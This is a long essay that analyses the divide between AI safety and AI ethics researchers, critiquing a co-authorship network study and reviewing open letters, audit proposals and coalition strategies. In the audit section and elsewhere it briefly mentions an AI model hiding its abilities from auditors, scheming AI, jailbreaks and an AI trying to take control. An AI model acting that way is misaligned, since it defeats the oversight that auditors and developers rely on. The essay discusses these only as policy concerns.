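Homophily is the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group. Here, two authors have a tie if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall. These figures are consistent if there are only two groups, even though the overall rate is higher than both group rates.

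If 100 ties join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are within safety, there must be about 277 ties between two safety researchers, because 277 out of 377 is 73.5%. The same calculation gives about 214 ties between two ethics researchers. Of these 591 ties in total, 491 (83.1%) are within a group. This overall rate is higher than either group's own rate because each cross-field tie lowers both groups' rates but counts only once in the total.

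If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of their ties would still have joined members of the same group. Safety researchers account for about 55% of the ends of these ties and ethics researchers for 45%, and 0.55² + 0.45² is about 0.51. The reported 83.1% is roughly two-thirds of the way from that baseline to complete separation, which would be 100%.

### What happened to the mixed authors

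This calculation has no category for the 2,328 mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated them. The homophily section of their appendix is empty. But the same two-group formula reproduces all ten overall rates in their results table to within a tenth of a percentage point, so they evidently didn't count mixed authors as a third group.

The 83.1% homophily figure doesn't appear to leave out the mixed authors, who make up more than half of the network and are the most likely to connect the two fields. Under the paper's definitions, when two people write a paper together, its score counts towards both of theirs. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, because it would have made at least one of them mixed. With the mixed authors left out, there would be no ties between the two groups, and homophily would be 100%.

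They more likely assigned each mixed author to the field that supplied most of that person's keywords. The 83.1% would then cover everyone in the network and measure how often people who lean towards one field write with others who lean the same way. That is worth knowing, but it differs from their claim that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

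Either method has a further problem: the papers that create the ties also determine the authors' labels, so co-authors will tend to share a label even if they don't prefer colleagues from their own field. Suppose everyone writes three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and belongs to the field of most of their papers. Two people who have written one safety paper together each have a three in four chance of counting as safety researchers. They will have the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two randomly chosen authors.

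Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors. Shuffling breaks the link between an author's label and the paper they wrote with a co-author, so the baseline is too low. A fairer test would label each member of a pair using only the papers that person wrote without the other. The result would probably still be above chance, because people specialise, but the published figures don't show how far above.

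They also built a network of papers, in which two papers are tied if they share an author. Overall homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2%, and for safety papers it is only 46.5%. If they counted only pure papers, as their use of the same formula suggests, more than half of the safety papers' ties lead to ethics papers. Prolific authors strongly affect this figure, since someone with ten papers in each field creates a hundred cross-field ties. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups have little to do with each other.

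### Steps from one author to another

Co-authors are one step apart, researchers who share a co-author but have never written together are two steps apart, and so on. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors are within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
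| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that only 16.9% of cross-field pairs are within five steps, compared with the 21.5% they would expect by chance. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%. By this measure, an ethics researcher is typically slightly closer to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Perhaps ethics researchers write in smaller teams, which would leave them with fewer co-authors.

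The 21.5% benchmark is also questionable. The average for all the pairs in the table, weighted by the number of purely safety and purely ethics authors, is only about 18.6% at five steps. Shuffling the labels among just those authors should have given roughly that number. Roytburg and Miller probably also included the mixed authors, who may have more papers and therefore more connections. Against 18.6%, the gap is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

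### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest path between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most ties, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of these paths. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is "exceedingly fragile" because it depends on so few people.

To check whether this pattern is unusual, they compared the real network with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept every tie but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but randomly changed who was tied to whom. They then removed up to 200 of the best-connected authors and repeated the calculation.

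| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: labels shuffled | Top 1%: ties changed | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: labels shuffled | Top 5%: ties changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% are still on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the 58.0% isn't specific to safety and ethics. People with a great many co-authors are on the shortest paths between almost any two groups. The remaining five percentage points are statistically significant but don't suggest an unusual dependence on brokers.

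After 100 removals, the share for the top 1% falls to zero in the real network, which Roytburg and Miller present as a collapse. It also falls to zero in both kinds of random network, probably because the top 1% are among the first 100 people removed, and someone who has been removed can't be on any path. In the table, the share for the top 5% drops by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with changed ties. This contradicts Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the random ones.

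The percentages measure how concentrated the paths are, not how many would remain if the best-connected people left. Two researchers might still reach each other through less prominent colleagues, perhaps in one more step. To show that contact is fragile, Roytburg and Miller would have to report how many cross-field pairs lose all connection after each removal, or how much longer the paths become.

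The evidence does support a more modest claim, that well-connected authors have a larger share of cross-field ties than other authors do, and that the fields would be more separate without them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But even then, about one tie in eleven crossed between the fields. Authors also seem to specialise more than chance would predict, and cross-field pairs seem somewhat less likely to be within a few steps of each other.

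### Researchers whom the conferences miss

The people in the network only partly match the two communities that argue in public. After filtering, the two conferences devoted to AI ethics contributed only 1,349 papers of any kind, so at least 54% of the purely ethics papers must have come from the other, more technical conferences. Computer scientists who measure bias in language models presumably wrote many of these, and they may have more in common with safety researchers than a sociologist or a lawyer would. The network also leaves out scholars who publish in law reviews or philosophy journals.

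The safety group is broad too. Its keywords include "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness", which engineers use for ordinary reliability problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that safety research has always included a great deal of such work. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, added papers that cite or are cited in 11 influential ones, screened 2,783 results and kept 383. They sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by inadequate monitoring of AI systems. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes a system's resistance to correction.

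Their search method affects this result. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in many papers on noisy data, and they left out online forums, where some of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the recent work on language models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the last two limits. Their review is good evidence that many people do safety research without focusing on extinction, but it can't show what share of the field they make up.

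The people who do focus on extinction often avoid conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" of companies and non-profits whose researchers publish their own work online, often on the forum LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in AI. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected other reasons in 2023. Some researchers told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's isolation.

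Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how the AI safety community recruits people and decides what to believe. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and debates the future on web forums. She decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models, where she keeps up with safety research through the same forums.

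Ahmed and colleagues describe four activities that maintain the community: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. Only the research papers could appear in a co-authorship network, and only if their authors sent them to a conference. Someone could spend years on the forums, adopt the community's views about what is important, and get a job through its contacts without having any ties in Roytburg and Miller's data.

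According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone comes to think alike. These findings suggest that members of the AI safety community may be closer to one another than their conference papers indicate. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, but that community also has its own conferences, institutes and vocabulary, and a similar study might find some of the same habits there.

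If all these people were in the network, the two fields would probably look further apart. A forum writer in Berkeley and a law professor who studies welfare algorithms are less likely to have a colleague in common than two computer scientists who both attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. But the proceedings of the 12 conferences also miss some cooperation, such as the second *International AI Safety Report*, which lists contributors from several camps.

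### References to the other field

Researchers who never write papers together may still read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for evidence of this in the revised version of their 2026 comparison of the two fields. They used a language model to check whether each of 3,536 papers referred to the other field at all, and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not.

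The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, so a paper can be high on both scales, on only one of them, or on neither.

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
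| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The figure of 95.4% sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper also counts as disengaged if its author had no reason to discuss them. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, for example how to keep a system working when someone tampers with its inputs. An author who doesn't mention racial discrimination in such a paper isn't necessarily refusing to discuss it.

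Only 32 papers in this literature, or 0.9%, are confrontational, and 26 of those come from the ethics side. Even among ethics papers that mention safety, only 5.5% are confrontational. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics, but few ethics researchers make such calls in their papers. They may be blunter on social media, which the study doesn't cover.

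The 59 bridging papers cover a fairly narrow range of subjects. Around 30% discuss moral reasoning, often by applying a safety method to the question of whose values an AI system should follow, and none is about robustness. The two fields seem to overlap much more often on what AI should do than on how to make it do that reliably.

These small categories depend on difficult judgements. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). After they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are less independent, because a persuasive explanation can change a person's mind even when it is wrong. The exact number of bridging papers is therefore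 uncertain, but plausible corrections would not raise the number of confrontational papers from a few dozen to hundreds.

### What researchers say about working together

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why so few study AI's effects through experiments, interviews or fieldwork with people. They divided survey respondents into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, but 77 of the 93 said they belonged to more than one research area. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than any other group.

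Disagreement about which risks are serious doesn't seem to be what keeps the researchers apart. Survey respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each of four risks was, including biased decisions and human extinction. Governance researchers differed only in thinking the risks were closer. Bo and colleagues conclude from the interviews that researchers mostly lack access to the right people and knowledge. One interviewee, whom the survey classed as a philosopher or ethicist, said that although the fields used different methods, "the mental structure is the same".

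Bo and colleagues found more agreement than the public debate would suggest, partly because they recruited mainly from a conference that exists to bring the two fields together. People who think the other side is a waste of time probably don't attend, so the agreement about risks may not hold for AI safety and ethics as a whole. The finding about technical researchers is harder to attribute to the sample, since even those who had chosen a mixed conference collaborated less across disciplines.

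The interviews also suggest reasons for separation that have little to do with extinction or bias. One student's supervisor cared about benchmark scores and building AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student avoided studies with human participants because colleagues in a theoretical group might dismiss them as "'woman' research". Money also matters. One researcher lost a grant and abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. A young researcher facing these pressures might never write with anyone from the other field, even if she admired its work.

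### Separation and harm

The shortage of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers also doesn't show that research has suffered. Specialists in different subjects write together less often than specialists in the same subject, so some separation is normal. Roytburg and Miller could have tested whether 83.1% is unusually high by calculating the same figure for other pairs of subjects at the same conferences, such as privacy and fairness, or translation and speech recognition. If those pairs were equally separate, the divide between safety and ethics would need no special explanation.

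Evidence of harm would have to come from the research itself, for example if one group repeated work the other had already done. Transformer reports two complaints of this kind about AI safety. Language-processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers who study the inner workings of models, ignore the established conferences and then "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of researchers fears that papers on scheming AI come mostly from a small, tight-knit set of authors whose shared expectations may lead them to see sinister intentions where there are none. The group compares this to the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. But both complaints are about safety researchers' distance from the rest of science, so more co-authors from AI ethics might not have helped.

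Bo and colleagues give an example that is closer to the divide. Technical researchers developed ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming that people would then use the systems better. Others tested this with real users and found that explanations could make people rely too much on the AI and make worse decisions. The developers might have learned this sooner if they had worked from the start with people who study users. Such a delay is a disadvantage of working separately, although the researchers who could have prevented it were specialists in human behaviour, not necessarily in ethics.

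## Attempts to make the two sides work together

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can cooperate without writing papers together, for example by asking a government for the same law or running the same tests on the same models. Since 2018 several authors have proposed ways to do this, and open letters and joint texts published since 2023 give some idea of which proposals could work. In each case it matters whether people from both sides backed the same concrete measure, because almost anyone will sign a statement that AI should benefit humanity.

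### Baum's new dividing line

Baum thought presentists and futurists were arguing about the wrong thing. He wanted to divide AI experts instead into "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think they should develop it for its own sake. On this view, people who worry about biased sentencing and people who worry about superintelligence are both societalists, and both disagree with computer scientists who think social consequences are not their responsibility. Baum saw the same intellectualist attitude in American science, where the National Science Foundation judges proposals on both intellectual merit and "broader impacts", but researchers often treat the impacts as less important.

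To show how the argument might change, he rewrote the passage where Crawford called warnings about superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph, and the neglected problems include both discrimination and the threat to humanity's existence.

Baum suggested that societalists cooperate on social norms, technical research and policy. He wanted it to be normal for AI researchers to try to benefit society, and proposed promoting this norm mainly through near-term problems, since AI researchers find these easier to take seriously. He expected the norm to last, as norms against slavery and racism have, so researchers would still care about society when the AI now considered long-term arrived. Some of them might also begin to think about future generations.

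For technical research, Baum pointed to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, one of its authors, told an interviewer that its problems made the distinction between near-term and long-term unnecessary, and that people from both factions had praised it. On policy, Baum expected lawyers and officials who deal with current AI to learn things they will need later. He wanted governments to hire more AI experts, and he thought a law written in general terms could outlive the technology it was written for. His example, from a legal scholar, was "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society".

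That example shows the weakness of very general agreements. Suppose a company wants to let anyone download a powerful model. An ethics researcher may think this benefits society because outsiders can inspect the model for bias, while a safety researcher may think it harms society because nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Both support the law, but it does not settle whether the company should release the model.

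The societalist label has a similar problem. Texas Public Radio describes effective accelerationists as wanting faster development because they expect medical advances and higher living standards. That makes them societalists by Baum's definition, although they reject most of what other societalists ask for. Indifference may have been the main obstacle to work on AI's social effects when Baum was writing, but by 2026 some of the most influential opponents of regulation had their own vision of society.

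People in AI ethics might also notice that Baum's plan uses present problems to bring in researchers, in the hope that some will move on to long-term ones. The plan isn't deceptive, because Baum considers having more people work on present problems a gain in itself. But it does make AI ethics look a little like a way to recruit people for AI safety.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

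In 2021, Stix and Maas made a more modest proposal for connecting the two camps, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had urged. It did not ask anyone to adopt a new identity. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the American constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein. In such an agreement, the parties support a concrete measure for different reasons and leave the reasons out of the text. For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some believe nature has rights, some want stable ecosystems and others think the species might yield a medicine. Judges do the same when they agree on how to decide a case but not on a general theory of the constitution.

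The approach suits disputes in which the parties can't expect to settle their deeper disagreement soon but need to make a practical decision anyway. The argument about AI seems to be such a dispute, because nobody will soon prove how much future people should count, and legislators are already writing laws.

Stix and Maas contrast a concrete certification scheme with vague principles. Two people who sign a principle that AI should be "fair and safe" agree on the words but may disagree about every case. Supporters of a certification scheme agree on what a company has to do, though they can have different reasons for wanting it. Baum's general law is a principle of the vague kind, so it fails as soon as somebody has to apply it.

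Stix and Maas think the two communities could work together in several areas of policy, and candidates are easy to think of. Requiring labels on AI-generated videos would protect voters from deception now and might preserve the public trust that a government would need in a later emergency. Limits on autonomous weapons would protect civilians whom a machine might mistake for soldiers, and would make fast-moving machines less likely to escalate a war. If the law protects whistleblowers, an employee can report a discriminatory product or a dangerous experiment.

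Their historical cases are nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and missile defence. Nanotechnology had a dispute similar to the one in AI, between people who hoped to build things atom by atom and a majority who worked on more practical materials. Baum cites a study by Selin, who found that this majority wanted attention and money to go to existing and near-term nanotechnology instead of the long-term kind. When the sides are that unequal, the smaller one has much more reason than the larger one to seek an agreement.

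Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They disagreed about how dangerous the research was but still agreed on using sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

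The Americans who opposed missile defence in the 1960s had even less in common. Some thought the interceptors wouldn't work, some objected to the cost, and others feared that working interceptors would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles. All of them could support the 1972 treaty that restricted such defences.

Stix and Maas concede that the approach has limits, and these cases suggest what some might be. An agreement may not survive a change in politics, as when the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. An agreement can also exclude people affected by the result. Few people from outside science took part at Asilomar, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on whether Harvard should do such research there. Setting a moral question aside also leaves it unanswered, and biologists are still arguing about altering human genes.

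### Working through mandatory audits

Independent audits are a good test of whether the two sides can work together, because people on both sides already ask for them. A draft law could, for example, bar a company from releasing a general-purpose AI model until an independent auditor has tested it for unlawful discrimination and dangerous abilities. The regulator would choose the auditor, and the company would pay for the audit and hand over the model and its training records. The auditor would then publish a summary of the results.

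The table gives plausible reasons for each clause, along with the dispute that each is likely to cause.

| Clause | An ethics researcher's reason | A safety researcher's reason | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator chooses the auditor | The company can't hire a friendly firm | The auditor can report bad news without losing a client | Whether auditors must include people the system affects, or only technical specialists |
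| Access to the model and training records | They show whose data the company used and where bias may come from | They show whether the model saw the test questions in training | Whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally |
| Tests for discrimination and dangerous abilities | Applicants get protection before the harm occurs | Nobody has to wait for an attack to discover the ability | How to divide the auditor's time |
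| A published summary | Journalists and rejected applicants can use it | Other companies can learn from the failures | Whether to withhold details that would help an attacker |

An ethics researcher and a safety researcher can support the same law without accepting each other's reasons, even if the first considers superintelligence a fantasy and the second thinks discrimination is a minor problem compared with extinction.

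More money can settle some of the disputes in the last column. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 hours at $300 an hour, and thorough tests would take 600 hours for discrimination and 700 for dangerous abilities. The two sides then disagree about which tests to cut by 300 hours. Adding those hours would cost $90,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. It might be a serious obstacle for a small firm, so the dispute returns if the law covers small firms.

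The agreement is much more likely to break down over what should happen after a model fails. If a model recommends lower salaries for women, the company can try to correct it and apply again. If it shows signs of hiding its abilities from the auditor, a safety researcher may want the company to stop training it altogether, and may not trust a later test it passes. Some ethics researchers want to ban certain uses, such as predictive policing, however well the software performs, and could come to see the audit as approving products that shouldn't exist.

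A law requiring audits can leave out why people want them, but it has to state who can block a release and on what grounds. The two sides could agree on a power to delay a release for, say, 90 days while the company fixes a fault. They would find it harder to agree on a power to ban a model permanently, because they would use it against different systems.

### Shared tests and a shared conference

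Roytburg and Miller have the more ambitious goal of making safety and ethics one discipline. They argue from their co-authorship data that the two fields are far apart, and they make three recommendations.

One proposal is to create shared benchmarks. A model might have to resist "jailbreaking" (attempts to talk it out of its safety rules) and treat different groups fairly in the same evaluation. This is sensible, but the results are hard to combine into one score. Suppose model A resists 99% of jailbreaks but approves loans for one group 10 percentage points more often than for an equally qualified group. Model B resists only 90% of jailbreaks but has a gap of 2 points. A single score would need a weight for each property, and choosing the weights would restart the argument about priorities. Setting a separate threshold for each property avoids the weights. If a model must resist at least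 95% of jailbreaks and have a gap of at most 5 points, both models fail, and each developer knows what to fix. People would still have to agree on the thresholds, but a safety researcher could propose the one for jailbreaks and an ethics researcher the one for fairness.

Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to hold joint tracks, workshops and doctoral events where technical and social scientists must write together and mixed panels review the work. Mixed panels seem useful because they would catch errors that one group might miss. Compulsory co-authorship is riskier because authors could add a colleague's name just to satisfy the rule, and their papers would count as progress in the kind of data that Roytburg and Miller use to measure the divide.

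Their last recommendation is to combine methods. Interpretability techniques from AI safety could help with the audits that ethics researchers want, for example by showing whether a lending model uses a person's postcode as a substitute for race. Participatory methods from AI ethics could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI system should follow. This is probably the most promising of the three recommendations, because researchers can borrow a method without forming a committee or taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

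Roytburg and Miller address their paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. They praise the association for combining safety, ethics and alignment in its mission, but observe that its call for papers still tends to put these topics in separate tracks. Separate tracks let reviewers judge work they understand, but a researcher who attends only her own track may meet researchers from the other side mainly during breaks.

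### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Musk.

Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" and the founding of DAIR, Gebru's institute, as signs that the two communities share a basic criticism of uncontrolled AI development. But within days of the letter calling for the moratorium, DAIR published a statement against the letter by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harm that large language models can do, lists the same four as authors. The letter had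 cited that paper in its first footnote as evidence for its concerns.

The four authors did not endorse the pause, but they agreed with some of the letter's other recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material. They objected that the letter gave these less prominence than fears about imaginary digital minds, and that it left out the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws to force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products do.

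Some people who were mainly concerned with present harm signed the letter calling for a moratorium. One was Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who led the Center for AI and Digital Policy. That same month, his organisation asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, partly because of bias and privacy risks. The moratorium therefore had supporters on both sides, but it is misleading to call this broad support, because some of the best-known researchers in AI ethics publicly rejected the letter.

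Stix and Maas's proposal helps to explain what went wrong. The letter included the reasons for its requests. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, so anyone who signed it seemed to endorse that question as well as the pause. It also called for audits, certification and legal liability for harm caused by AI, and the four authors might well have signed a text that contained only those requests and their own demand for disclosure.

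Even a better draft of the letter would have faced obstacles. Their statement also attacked longtermism as a dangerous ideology, and the Future of Life Institute was well known for its interest in existential risk. Gebru and Torres later objected to lending such groups legitimacy, an objection that would apply to any letter from the institute. The laboratories did not pause.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

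In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. A brief introduction listed concerns including lost jobs, lost civil liberties and human extinction.

This statement comes closer to an incompletely theorized agreement, because its signatories would agree on hardly anything else. They included Hinton and Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The statement did less to unite AI ethics and AI safety, because its best-known signatories from AI research were mostly people who had been warning about loss of control for years.

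A ban on superintelligence offers little to someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Companies could obey it and still sell biased hiring software. Gebru and Torres have a reason to support a ban, since they question whether anyone should build AGI. But their reason concerns the builders as much as the technology, and the statement does not mention the builders.

The statement also divided the safety side. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on an online forum, describes two camps among people who identify with that community. One believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Both camps could sign the May 2023 sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction a "global priority",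 because it did not include a plan of action. Altman and Amodei signed that sentence but not the call for a ban.

The post is partisan, and many safety researchers probably fit neither camp. Still, the division it describes makes it harder to get "the two sides" to agree. On whether to build superintelligence at all, a safety campaigner who wants a ban may be closer to an ethics researcher at DAIR than to a safety researcher at an AI company.

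### A joint list from two rival forecasts

The most successful attempt involved only a few people. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between its view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with people who had written *AI 2027*.

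In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that make sense under either forecast, rather than a forecast halfway between the two. They agreed that developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe, because nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can keep track of what the industry is doing. They also thought that AI's spread through the economy could be beneficial and that nobody should let AI improve itself without outside monitoring.

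Audits are useful on both forecasts. If AI advances slowly, auditors will find ordinary faults in products that people have begun to depend on, and if it advances quickly, they may be among the first outsiders to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor would give up little by supporting the measure against unmonitored self-improvement, because if they are right, there will be little self-improvement to monitor.

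The article is a limited test of cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor used to write mainly about AI's present effects in a newsletter called AI Snake Oil, but they announced in the same guide that they were turning to the medium term and had renamed the newsletter. They disagree with *AI 2027* mostly about how fast AI will advance and how large its effects will be. The agreed measures don't specifically address discrimination, copyright or working conditions, which a text that Gebru could sign would probably need to cover.

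The article also leaves open how strict the rules should be. Someone who expects superhuman AI next year may want auditors to visit laboratories every week, while someone who expects decades of gradual change may think an annual visit is enough. This is a minor gap in a magazine article, but legislators would have to decide how strict to be.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown. According to Texas Public Radio, Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and other chief executives did so after Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Nvidia's Jensen Huang became a leading opponent of the idea.

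Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators seem similar to the auditors in the draft law, and both sides have asked for independent checks on these companies. But the plan relies on a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw, rather than a legal duty. Evaluators who check only whether development is moving too fast also wouldn't help an applicant whom a model has treated unfairly. Before supporting the plan, an ethics researcher could reasonably demand that the checks be required by law and that they cover unfair treatment. Neither change would conflict with preventing the outcomes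 that concern Amodei.

Many critics doubted that the executives meant what they said. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the common charges that the companies issue warnings to get publicity, distract from present harms or bring about rules that only large firms can satisfy. He writes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. About 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

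This is good evidence that the fear is not a corporate invention, but weaker evidence about what particular rules would do. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer a law that his company can afford to follow and a smaller rival can't. People in AI ethics can therefore read a proposed rule and work out who would benefit from it without having to decide whether Amodei is sincere.

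### How broad should the safety movement be?

Narayanan and Kapoor's October 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology starts from the possibility, which they think few people have considered, that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and make AI less safe. Since they don't accuse anyone of lying, evidence of sincerity, such as Alexander's, doesn't count against their argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by agreeing with the safety community and effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes, as they did before COVID-19. They think cybersecurity is even worse, because specialists there do not usually model the largest possible failures. Insurers recognise the problem, and Lloyd's of London does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. About five years ago, Narayanan was already teaching his students at Princeton that a chain of failures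 could bring down practically the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore think Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet deserves study, though they find the wording somewhat exaggerated.

They also take slow damage seriously and credit Kasirzadeh with the idea of accumulative risk. One of their examples is that people who get their news from a chatbot click through to newspapers much less often than people who use a search engine, which speeds up the decline of journalism.

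They disagree with the safety community about longtermism, existential risk from AI and, just as importantly, the remedy. They see AI as something that amplifies risks society already faces, and they object to treating the resulting dangers as "AI safety" problems that researchers can solve through alignment. If AI makes it easier to create a dangerous virus, for example, a government can prepare for pandemics, which will help whether the virus comes from a laboratory, an AI user or an animal. Someone who fears superintelligence can support such preparations too, but will regard them as insufficient because they can't stop an AI system that is trying to take control.

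This leaves a fairly large area in which people could cooperate without agreeing about extinction. People close to AI safety have made different suggestions about whether they should do so as a single movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader base. It describes a field whose members long preferred closed meetings and dense blog posts to public campaigning because they thought a small group of clever people could do the job. Advocates may now have to give up some control over their message to gain the public's support.

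A broad movement would have more members and more votes, but it would also need positions on more subjects. If half its members joined because of data centres in their neighbourhoods and half because of the risk of human extinction, a law that moved data centres to remote areas would satisfy only the first group, and the leaders would have to decide whether to treat it as a success.

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests that safety advocates should work through separate groups with different allies, so that no single group has to satisfy everybody. One could present AI risk as a security issue to people who are tough on crime, while another could form alliances over labour policy. This fits Stix and Maas's idea well, because a trade union could support a rule on automated dismissal without joining a campaign about superintelligence. Having separate groups would also allow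 the others to continue if one group's reputation suffered.

The union might still suspect that its partners will later lose interest in workers. The groups could reduce this suspicion by disclosing their funders and committing in writing to specific measures, which the union could check.

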